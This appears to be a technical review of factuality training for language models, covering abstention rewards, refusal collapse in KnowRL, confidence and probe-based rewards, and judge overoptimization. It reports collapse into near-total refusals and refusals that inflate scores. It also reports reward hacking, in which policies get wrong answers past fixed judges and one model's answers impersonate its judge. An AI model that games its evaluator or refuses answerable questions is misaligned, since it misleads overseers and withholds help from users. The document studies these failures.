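Under Binary RAR, "I don't know" earns the full reward of 1 because it contradicts no document. An attempted answer earns 1 with probability p, the chance that it is correct, so its expected reward is lower unless p = 1. A verifier that misses half of the wrong answers halves this difference, but guessing still has the lower expected reward.

As with long answers, only the KL penalty gives the policy a reason to keep answering. At the optimum, answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds, and this now applies to correct answers and abstentions:

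$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{correct})}{\pi^*(\text{abstain})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{correct})}{\pi_0(\text{abstain})}$$

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, abstains 10% of the time and answers incorrectly 50% of the time. With the coefficients Tong Chen and colleagues used, training would remove almost all the wrong answers, leaving about 80% correct answers and 20% abstentions.

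As with the year in a biography, this works only if the policy can tell the correct answer from the wrong ones. If it can't, it can only change how often it answers at all. If q is the share of attempts, q₀ is that share before training, and each attempt has a chance p of being right, the best policy now satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\; e^{-(1-p)/\beta}$$

With β at 0.001 and a starting model that attempts 90% of questions, the optimal policy attempts a question more often than not only if p is above 99.8%. Tripling β lowers this threshold to 99.3%. A policy trained all the way to this optimum would decline almost every question it had any real doubt about.

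The trained Qwen3-8B model stopped well short of that. Tong Chen and colleagues tested it on PopQA, a set of short questions about more and less famous subjects, and on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions. They told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, then ran a separate test in which the models had to answer. The original model's shares of correct answers and abstentions in the table are calculated from its other figures.

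| Percentage | PopQA, original | PopQA, Binary RAR | GPQA, original | GPQA, Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| Abstained | 8.4 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 27.5 |
| Correct | 20.4 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Correct among attempted questions | 22.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 60.9 |
| Correct when forced to answer | 20.2 | 20.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

Averaged over the two tests, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% under Binary RAR and to 42.3% under VeriScore. The gap between the two rewards was wider for the 4B model, whose wrong answers fell from 68.7% to 41.9% under Binary RAR and to 62.2% under VeriScore.

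The model mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. On PopQA, correct answers fell by 2.4 points and wrong answers by 44.4, so only about one in twenty of the newly declined questions would have been answered correctly. On GPQA the share was about one in six, below the one in four expected from random guessing among four options. When forced to answer, the model was about as accurate as before, so training had not removed its knowledge.

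The model still attempted 45% of the PopQA questions, though it got only 40% of those right. The KL penalty can't explain this, because the formula predicts that a model with that accuracy would always abstain. The likelier reason is that training ended early. GRPO's comparisons help to explain why a short run mostly increases abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong. On those questions, an occasional abstention earns more than the wrong answers in its group, so it quickly becomes more likely. If all eight rollouts are either correct or abstaining, they all earn 1 and create no pressure to abstain. This happens in 92% of groups for a question that the policy answers correctly 99% of the time.

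A longer run could therefore teach the model to abstain on questions it usually gets right. The early-stopping rule might not catch this in time. The ten benchmarks it uses include PopQA and GPQA, but only in the version that requires an answer, where a model can't lose points by abstaining. The open-ended chat benchmarks would probably show the problem only after the model had begun to decline ordinary requests.

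### KnowRL and the collapse into refusals

KnowRL shows how easily abstention can become a model's main response. Ren and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models that write long reasoning before they answer. The reward adds three scores: 1 or −1 for the format, the answer grade in the first table, and the share of factual claims in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, does the grading.

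If only the answer grade differs between attempting and refusing, an attempt with probability p of being correct earns 3p − 1 on average and a refusal earns 1, so the break-even confidence is two thirds. If the reasoning before an attempt also scores 0.5 higher than the reasoning before a refusal, the break-even confidence drops to one half.

On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, KnowRL reduced a distilled DeepSeek model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered five questions correctly both before and after training. For a model that gets about 2% of such questions right, refusing is the better policy, since an attempt earns about −0.94 on average.

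The answer grade seems to cause nearly all of this increase in refusals. When Ren and colleagues removed the score for reasoning, training still raised refusals from 20.3% to 37.3% of the questions. When they removed the answer grade instead, refusals fell to 17.3%. Changing the grade for a refusal from 1 to −1 lowers the break-even confidence to zero. With that change, refusals rose at first, then fell back to 20.3% as the model learned to guess.

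Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL and found that the outcome depended on the setup. The published method begins with a cold start, a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The paper gives a learning rate of 0.00001, but the released configuration sets it ten times higher. The table shows the percentage of refusals in successive fifths of each training run.

| Run | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
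|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, paper's learning rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No cold start, paper's learning rate | 7.2 | 14.2 | 33.7 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
| Cold start, released learning rate | 0.9 | 15.7 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| No cold start, released learning rate | 65.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Amatya and colleagues also found that the released code mistakenly dropped the tag that opens the reasoning, so the judge extracted 5.3 facts per response instead of 11.8. They fixed this error in another run without a cold start, which still ended with 98.3% refusals.

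When the questions are hard enough, the reward favours collapse into refusal, so the stable run needs explaining. In one test, the cold start cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%, which leaves GRPO few to reinforce. At a refusal rate of 0.2%, a group of eight would contain a refusal less than 2% of the time. The stable run finished with an average reward of about −0.64, although the published formula gives a refusal in the correct format at least 2. The run avoided collapse because it hardly ever sampled refusals, but it didn't learn to abstain when unsure either.

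### How refusing can raise a score

Amatya and colleagues also tested the model that the KnowRL team released, using 500 SimpleQA questions. Its score, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, in line with the published gain. The original model attempted 449 questions and got 9 right, while the trained model refused 93% of the questions and got only 2 of the remaining 35 right.

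Such a score goes up whenever a model refuses questions that it would have answered less accurately than average, even if it learns nothing and gives fewer correct answers. Luck also matters with so few attempts. A model that picked 35 questions at random and answered them with the original 2% accuracy would get at least two right about 15% of the time. Deducting a point for each wrong answer doesn't solve the problem, because a model that refused everything would then score 0, while both of these would score well below zero.

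Binary RAR's accuracy on attempted PopQA questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. This ratio also counts only attempted questions, but it means more because the model kept almost nine tenths of its correct answers. Such a ratio is informative only alongside the number of correct answers and the abstention rate.

### Doubt about single claims

When a question calls for a long answer, declining to answer at all also discards the parts the model would get right. Two methods from 2026 instead have the model rate its confidence in parts of its reasoning or in individual claims, then build the answer from the high-confidence parts. VeriScore provides the labels for both, so neither needs gold answers.

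*Only Say What You Know* teaches a model to label each step of its reasoning, for example as "reliable" or "unreliable", and to leave out of its answer what it has marked as doubtful. To create training examples, it converts each step's VeriScore into a label, and GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model is then fine-tuned on these examples. The smaller models also go through a second stage, in which a stronger model corrects their own outputs word by word. Both stages train the model by imitation, without a reward.

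The table gives average scores on five tests of long answers. The score combines factual precision with the number of supported claims, capped at a target, so short answers lose points and a complete refusal gets zero.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Whole-answer abstention | 37.9 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
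| VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Reliability labels | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Reliability labels and second stage | 66.1 | 70.6 | – | – |

Reliability labels scored higher than both rewards on every model, but the comparison may overstate their advantage. On biographies, Binary RAR left Qwen3-8B's score almost unchanged, at 40.1 compared with 39.9. Yet when Tong Chen and colleagues trained the same model with Binary RAR, it kept nearly all of its correct claims and dropped three quarters of the others. If the target is 20 supported claims, that change would raise the combined score from about 35 to 51. The different metric therefore doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the Binary RAR baseline may have had less training or a different setup.

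*Think Through Uncertainty* goes down to single claims and does use reinforcement learning. Its method, CURE, has the model reason about the question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A doubtful date might get 0.3. The factuality reward for a list of N claims is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - 0.6)$$

where z is 1 if the judge finds the claim correct and 0 otherwise. A correct claim adds 0.4, a wrong one costs 0.6, and leaving a claim out costs nothing. This is the abstention problem again with c at 1.5, so including a claim pays if it has more than a 60% chance of passing. Unlike the break-even point of a precision reward, this one stays the same whatever else the answer contains. True filler would still earn 0.4 per claim, so a list that fails an automated check for relevance gets −1 instead.

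CURE trains the confidence ratings separately, before it applies the factuality reward, because a single reward for both goals tended to produce high confidence in everything. A language model corrects the ratings to match the judge's verdicts, leaving the claims unchanged, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the corrected version. Later training with the factuality reward applies only to the words of the claims, not to the ratings.

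The table shows the percentage of correct claims after each stage. The comparison is with Xilun Chen and colleagues' three-part reward, and there was no test against Binary RAR.

| Model | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.5 | 45.7 |
| Three-part reward | 79.4 | 47.1 |
| CURE, before training the confidence ratings | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| CURE, after training the confidence ratings | 89.8 | 64.7 |
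| CURE, after the factuality reward | 90.2 | 65.9 |

Most of the gain on biographies came from training the confidence ratings offline, while the online factuality reward added only 1.2 points. This is surprising because the DPO pairs contain the same claims and differ only in how confidently the model rates them. Perhaps a model that reasons about its doubts also lists fewer doubtful claims. But the ratings themselves became less accurate on biographies, as the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 12 points in the original model to 19 in the final one.

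After training, a filter removes every claim rated below a chosen confidence, and the model writes the final answer from the remaining claims with the ratings attached. The operator can make answers more or less cautious by changing that cutoff, without retraining, whereas a reward fixes the break-even point during training. The filter works only as well as the ratings separate true claims from false ones. On FactBench, another test of long answers, a randomly chosen correct claim had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance.

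## Can the model judge its own answers?

CURE trains a model to rate its own confidence, but this training relies on VeriScore's web searches. If the model's confidence could be used directly as the reward, training would need no search and no large verifier. The reward would also reflect what the model knows. A judge that searches the web rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-remembered fact, whereas a confidence score gives the remembered fact a higher reward.

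The basic objection is that confidence measures how much the model agrees with itself. Suppose a model is asked ten times where Wollstonecraft was born, and it answers Yorkshire nine times and London, the correct answer, once. If the reward for each answer is the share of attempts that agree with it, Yorkshire gets 0.9 and London gets 0.1. In a GRPO group with seven answers of Yorkshire and one of London, London gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so the update pushes hardest against the only correct answer.

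A judge built from the same model as the policy tends to accept the errors the policy makes most often, while an outside judge also makes mistakes but not necessarily the same ones. Using the model's own confidence as feedback can therefore discourage guesses, but it can't correct a misconception.

### Confidence as the whole reward

Tian and colleagues tried a confidence score in FactTune, their offline method from 2023. GPT-3.5 turns each claim in a biography into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times, and the method groups answers that mean the same. If 70% of the answers say 1955 and 30% say 1953, the expected confidence is

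$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

A claim's score is the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right, provided that the model is calibrated, meaning that claims given 70% confidence are true 70% of the time. A simpler version uses the share of the most common answer, here 0.7. The biography's score is the average over its claims. A vague question such as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might draw both "cello" and "basketball", which would lower the confidence even if the model could identify his instrument.

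Under both versions, a biography gets the same credit whether it says 1953 or 1955, so the score mostly teaches the model which topics to write about. In the Wollstonecraft example, both birthplaces would get an expected confidence of 0.82. London is no longer at a disadvantage, but the score still encourages the model to mention her birthplace, which it usually gets wrong.

The table compares the simpler confidence score with FactTune's other score, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The counts are facts per answer.

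| Model and score | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, before DPO | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-1, Wikipedia | 14.5 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-1, confidence | 9.7 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama-2, before DPO | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2, confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

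Training on the model's own confidence reduced errors in every case. For Llama-1's biographies, it matched Wikipedia-based feedback on precision (82% versus 81%), but produced a third fewer correct facts. In the medical answers, it cut Llama-1's errors by 19%, compared with 39% for Wikipedia-based feedback. The model may have been confident in many of the remaining errors, which would explain the smaller reduction, but the experiment doesn't test this.

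The comparison has two flaws. The evaluation follows the same FActScore procedure as the Wikipedia score, which gives that score an advantage. The confidence scores always came from Llama-1, so in the Llama-2 results, one model was judging another. GPT-4 rated the confidence-trained model more fluent than the model before DPO in 75% of comparisons, but the Wikipedia-trained model in only 33%.

### A checklist prepared in advance

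One way to answer the objection is to check the model's knowledge against evidence before using it as a standard. In RLFH, the policy judges its own statements against Wikipedia passages, but this puts retrieval back into every training step. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, KLCF, that does all its retrieval before training starts.

For each of about 13,000 questions, the starting model writes eight answers. An extraction model lists the claims in these answers, and Qwen2.5-72B checks each claim against passages from a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. After duplicates and unimportant claims are removed, the supported claims form a checklist for the question. With the 14-billion-parameter model, each question had an average of 38 supported claims, of which 11 made the checklist.

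The same verdicts also train a truthfulness model, a copy of the starting model fine-tuned to distinguish supported claims from refuted ones without looking anything up.

During training, a verifier compares the policy's answer with the checklist and marks each item as consistent, contradicted or missing. With C, X and M as the three counts, and s̄ as the truthfulness model's average score for the claims in the answer, the factual part of the reward is

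$$R = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{C}{C+X+M} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{C}{C+X} + \frac{1}{2}\,\bar{s}$$

Suppose the checklist for Wollstonecraft has 11 items, and a biography agrees with six, contradicts one and omits four. If the biography's claims average 0.8 for truthfulness, its reward is 0.14 + 0.21 + 0.40 = 0.75. The first term rewards coverage, and filler can't raise it because the checklist is fixed. True filler can still raise the last term, because that term is based on the average truthfulness of the claims.

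Auxiliary rewards limit the damage. A small preference model rates general quality, and its rating has a weight of 0.1. This rating partly replaces the KL penalty, which the main runs left out. An answer in the wrong format loses 1 point. A length penalty starts at 850 tokens and reaches 1 point at 2,048. Answers grew from about 100 tokens to 700 during training, so the length penalty probably didn't affect most of them.

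The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the pretrained model. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1 per answer. Win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Self-Eval-P(True) baseline uses the model's own estimate of the probability that a claim is true.

| Training | Biographies: precision | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall | LongFact: win rate |
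|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 68.5% | 0.61 | – |
| FActScore reward | 54.8% | 69.0% | 0.63 | 54.7% |
| Self-Eval-P(True) | 52.0% | 71.8% | 0.23 | 8.6% |
| KLCF, checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 0.73 | 95.0% |
| KLCF, truthfulness only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 0.63 | 36.8% |
| KLCF, both | 61.2% | 70.4% | 0.78 | 94.6% |

When the only judge was a model that never looked anything up, training produced the highest precision in the table. But on LongWiki, a test based on Wikipedia articles, the same run cut recall from 0.66 to 0.37. On LongFact, Self-Eval-P(True) lost most of its detail, with recall falling from 0.61 to 0.23. The checklist restores the detail but does little for precision by itself, so KLCF needs both the checklist and the model's own judgment.

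KLCF didn't always beat outside checking. In runs that started from a model already fine-tuned to reason, a FActScore reward gave higher precision than KLCF on biographies (57.6% against 55.7%) and on LongWiki (64.7% against 59.7%), though with fewer supported claims. The evaluation also used the same verifier that had labelled KLCF's training claims and, except on LongWiki, the same copy of Wikipedia, so it would miss any mistakes it shared with the training labels. But in the run from the pretrained model, precision also rose on LongWiki, from 43.5% to 55.2%, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on that copy of Wikipedia.

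A misconception that Wikipedia refutes can enter the checklist only through a mistake by the verifier, but it can still get a high score from the truthfulness model. That model was right on 83% of claims in a test with equal numbers of true and false ones. The starting model had already reached 81% with a few examples in its prompt, so fine-tuning on verdicts based on Wikipedia corrected rather little. The fine-tuning data also left out claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, although these outnumbered the refuted claims by more than four to one. Many invented details about obscure subjects would fall into that group. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the method could reinforce the starting model's errors.

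Once preparation is done, computing the reward takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for a FActScore reward, which makes it 8.3 times as fast. The paper reports that the whole step is 5.4 times as fast. Preparation takes about 20 hours of elapsed time, which the faster reward makes up after about 78 steps. The paper describes the checklists as reusable for models of other sizes, but its experiments used a separate set for each size.

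### Reading the reward from inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may indicate that a claim is doubtful even if the model's written judgment of it is unreliable. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probes to read this signal and turn it into a reward. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), trains the model to correct its own mistakes. They applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model with 12 billion parameters.

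The policy writes a long answer to a question about a subject such as medicine, law or history. A frozen copy of the starting model processes the answer, and one probe uses the model's activations to locate each checkable detail, such as a name, date or citation. Another probe estimates the probability that each detail is false. Details with a probability of at least 0.7 can go to the repair stage.

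In this setup, the policy receives the answer again with one detail flagged as a possible hallucination, and it writes a short continuation that maintains, retracts or corrects that detail. The algorithm groups 32 attempts at the same flagged detail and compares their rewards. Training therefore directly rewards only the continuation, not the original answer.

Two further probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, estimate whether a repair has resolved the error. The reward is this estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Before the probe's score is used, the frozen model also evaluates the repair as an ordinary text judge. An illegible repair gets a reward of −0.2, and one that is too vague gets 0.

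Retracting is easier than correcting, because the policy only has to flag the doubtful detail. Retractions therefore receive 65% of their score, and an adjustable deduction steers the policy towards six corrections for every four retractions. The policy still learned to retract before it learned to correct. After 60 steps, it properly retracted half of the errors the probes detected and corrected fewer than 3%. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

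Maintaining a detail always earns a reward of 0, while any clear and specific retraction earns at least 0.065, so the policy has no incentive to defend a detail, even a true one. The share of wrongly flagged true details that it kept fell from 37% before training to practically zero afterward.

### What makes up the 58% reduction

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, comes from using the policy and the probes together. The probes flag suspect details as the policy writes. When they flag one, the policy drafts 32 repairs. A majority vote chooses the type of action to take, and the highest-scoring repair of that type goes into the text directly after the mistake. A typical repair begins "actually, let me check that", and the policy continues writing from the end of the repair.

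The table follows the number of false details per answer, averaged over three runs. The last count is calculated from the published rates.

| Stage | False details per answer | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy without repairs | 15.8 | 10 |
| With repairs in the text, before counting what they resolve | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting resolved errors | 7.4 | 13 |

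Without the probes, the trained model would keep only the first 10 points of the gain. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the starting model, so that part of the gain didn't come from saying less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of comparisons, so their general quality seems unchanged.

The largest part, 35 points, comes from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of the answer after a correction appears in its own text. Much of this effect doesn't depend on training. When Prasad and colleagues put repairs by the untrained Gemma into its answers, false details fell from 17.5 to 13.0, a reduction of 26 points. The untrained system's total reduction was about 31%, counting the false details those repairs resolved. The trained system reaches about 57% with a single draft per repair, so training accounts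 for a little under half of that total.

The final 13 points come from the repairs. In each answer, the probes catch about 5.4 of the 9.6 false details, and the policy resolves 3.1 of those. It also retracts or alters 0.9 true details, which the calculation subtracts. The policy resolves nearly two thirds of the errors it fixes by retracting them, so the false statement stays in the answer, followed by a withdrawal.

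Repairs can also spoil an answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the policy began with a good correction. It later denied knowing of the case, and for the rest of the answer it kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. About 3% of answers went wrong this way.

### What outside evidence still contributes

Both KLCF and RLFR rely on outside evidence. For RLFR, Gemini 2.5 Pro gathered it through web search before training. Gemini extracted about five million details from nearly 77,000 answers and checked each one twice. It then graded some 659,000 repairs written by the starting model. The probes learned to predict Gemini's labels, so they could replace the searches during training.

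This makes each reward far cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's search fees for the first 300 steps would have been $344,064, while computing the rewards with their own system cost $3,818, about one ninetieth as much. That comparison leaves out labelling the 659,000 repairs, which would have cost about $23,000 at the same price per request. With labelling included, the rewards for a single run would cost about one thirteenth as much as the search fees. Further runs on the same model could reuse the probes.

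The labels also weaken the objection that a model can be confidently wrong, because a probe can learn where confidence is misleading. It might learn, for instance, that exact legal citations are often wrong even when the model generates them with high confidence. But the probe can't distinguish a new misconception from a true belief if both produce the same patterns in the activations. The probes miss about four in ten false details, and confident errors are probably overrepresented among those they miss.

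In RLFR, a missed error never reaches the repair stage, so it earns no direct reward. A confidence reward would be worse, because it would reinforce the error. The greater risk in RLFR is that a correction replacing one misconception with another could earn a high score.

Probes selected better repairs than the model's written ratings did. Untrained Gemma drafted 256 repairs for each error, and either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 selected the best one. A single draft resolved 17% of the errors, the draft Gemma rated highest resolved 22%, and the draft the probes selected resolved 34%. This suggests that the activations contain information missing from the written ratings. But the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded repairs, while Gemma had only instructions, so some of the difference may come from training. In an earlier version of the experiment, a policy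 trained on Gemma's written ratings became more prone to hallucination, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to the judge's poor ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

Gemini also graded the final results, with the same prompts and tools that produced the training labels. If it systematically misjudged some kinds of claim, the probes would have learned the mistake and the evaluation would have repeated it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate.

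### Why the reward probes read a frozen model

During training, the reward probes are applied to the activations of the frozen starting model as it processes the policy's repair. If they were applied to the policy's own activations, training could change those activations to raise the score without improving the text. Because the starting model is frozen, the policy can affect the score only through what it writes.

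The policy could still produce text that misleads the frozen model and its probes, a weakness of any fixed judge. The probes were also trained on repairs by the starting model, so they may become less accurate as the policy's writing changes. The text checks, the KL penalty and the cap of 0.95 on the score limit how much the policy can gain from such weaknesses. Prasad and colleagues think their precautions worked in this experiment but accept that they might not with longer training.

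The best evidence for their view is that repairs improved according to Gemini as well as the probes. With a single draft, the share of caught errors that the policy resolved rose from 17% to 52%. A policy that had merely learned to mislead the probes would not have improved so much under a judge that searched the web. But Gemini supplied the labels, so this result can't rule out mistakes that Gemini and the probes share.

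Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still work on the trained policy's own activations, which would remove the need to run a second model after training. They used the probes to select the best of 32 repairs. The selected repairs resolved 55.3% of caught errors when the probes were applied to the policy's activations and 55.5% when they were applied to the frozen model's.

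The close match shows that training didn't distort the policy's activations in a way that disrupted the probes' choices. It is weaker evidence that those choices are still good. Before training, selecting from 32 drafts raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. After training, it raised the rate only from 52% to 55%, although the share of errors corrected rather than retracted rose from 17% to 23%. The drafts may have become so similar that there was little to choose between, or the probes may have become worse at ranking them. Comparing the probes' scores with Gemini's grades for individual repairs, before and after training, would help distinguish these explanations.

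The probes that find suspect details worked almost as well on the trained policy as on the starting model, catching 61% of false details instead of 62% and raising about 1.3 false alarms per answer instead of 1.2. This is less surprising, because the reward never depended on whether these probes flagged a detail, so training put little pressure on the policy to produce false details that they would miss.

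## How far can a model learn to fool a fixed judge?

A policy changes with every update, but its judge usually stays the same for the whole run. Any error in the judge therefore lasts until the end of training, by which time the policy has written thousands of answers that could have triggered it.

A model trained with GRPO can learn to exploit such a mistake without intending to. Suppose all eight biographies in a group give the wrong year for Wollstonecraft's death, and the judge misses the error in one of them because the sentence is oddly worded. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the update makes that wording more probable, so the judge accepts more wrong answers even though it hasn't changed.

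A judge's low error rate before training is therefore weak evidence that it will stay accurate during training. People measured that rate on answers such as those in the audit of VeriScore, but each update moves the policy towards text on which nobody has tested the judge.

Selection can produce the effect even if no weights change. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge its own programs. When one program per problem was picked at random, the share the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the real tests. Picking the program the judge rated highest from each set of 16 widened the gap to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

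### A score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training continues for too long. Their judge was a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then trained policies to score well on the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

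The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. If a run peaked at 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), continuing to 74 nats would undo the whole gain, provided the formula still holds that far out.

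Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Simple random errors in the reward wouldn't cause the fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, just by less than the difference in scores.

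Offline training can overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model.

### Small policies against frozen judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied a setup closer to online factuality training, using GRPO with rewards for answers that a language model accepts. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang fine-tuned them on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, then trained them with GRPO on 5,473 other GSM8K problems, with 64 rollouts per step and no KL penalty. The judge was given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct, Yes or No. The reward depended on how much more probable Yes was than No under the judge's predictions.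 Wang tested 12 pairings of these policies with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, running each pairing two to four times.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Wang sets the threshold for acceptance at the start of training, at the level where the judge accepts 80% of correct answers. The fooled fraction, h, then measures how far the false-positive rate has moved from its initial value, FPR₀, towards 1:

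$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

With the 0.5B policy and a 3B Qwen judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86:

$$h = \frac{0.86 - 0.265}{1 - 0.265} = \frac{0.595}{0.735} \approx 0.81$$

The judge had lost about four fifths of its ability to reject wrong answers. The table shows results for the 0.5B policy with seven judges. AUC is the probability that, before training, the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The policy initially solved 33% of the held-out problems.

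| Judge | AUC | FPR before | FPR after | Fooled fraction | Held-out answers accepted | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
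| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% |

The 3B Qwen judge accepted 57% of the policy's held-out answers before training and 91% after 150 steps, but the policy's average accuracy never rose above its starting level. The fooled fraction passed 0.3 after only about 17 steps, or 1,100 rollouts. Xilun Chen and colleagues' factuality run had about 16,000 rollouts, so even a fairly short run is long enough for a policy to find this kind of weakness.

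The accepted answers were mostly ordinary wrong solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the first error was in the plan in 127 and in the arithmetic in 54. In nearly every combination, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected.

A more capable policy learned cruder tricks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

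### What determines how badly a judge is fooled?

Judges with higher AUC tended to be fooled less. Across Wang's 12 combinations, the Spearman correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). AUC is only a rough guide, though. The 3B Qwen and 8B Llama judges had almost the same AUC, but their fooled fractions were 0.82 and 0.67.

It is less clear what determines how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge. The speed could depend on the judge's own skill or on the gap between the judge and the policy. Wang compared a 0.5B policy and 3B Qwen judge with a 1.5B policy and 7B Qwen judge. The first pair has the larger gap in the judge's favour, so if the gap determined the speed, its judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other pair.

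This comparison supports the judge's own skill as the explanation, but the full set of results is inconclusive. The time until the fooled fraction reached 0.3 correlated at 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals included zero. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about a policy that is much more capable than its judge.

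### Was the judge to blame for the lack of progress?

Wang repeated the training with a reward based on whether the final answer was correct. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is no detectable improvement even with a perfect reward, so its flat accuracy with the 3B judge can't be attributed to that judge.

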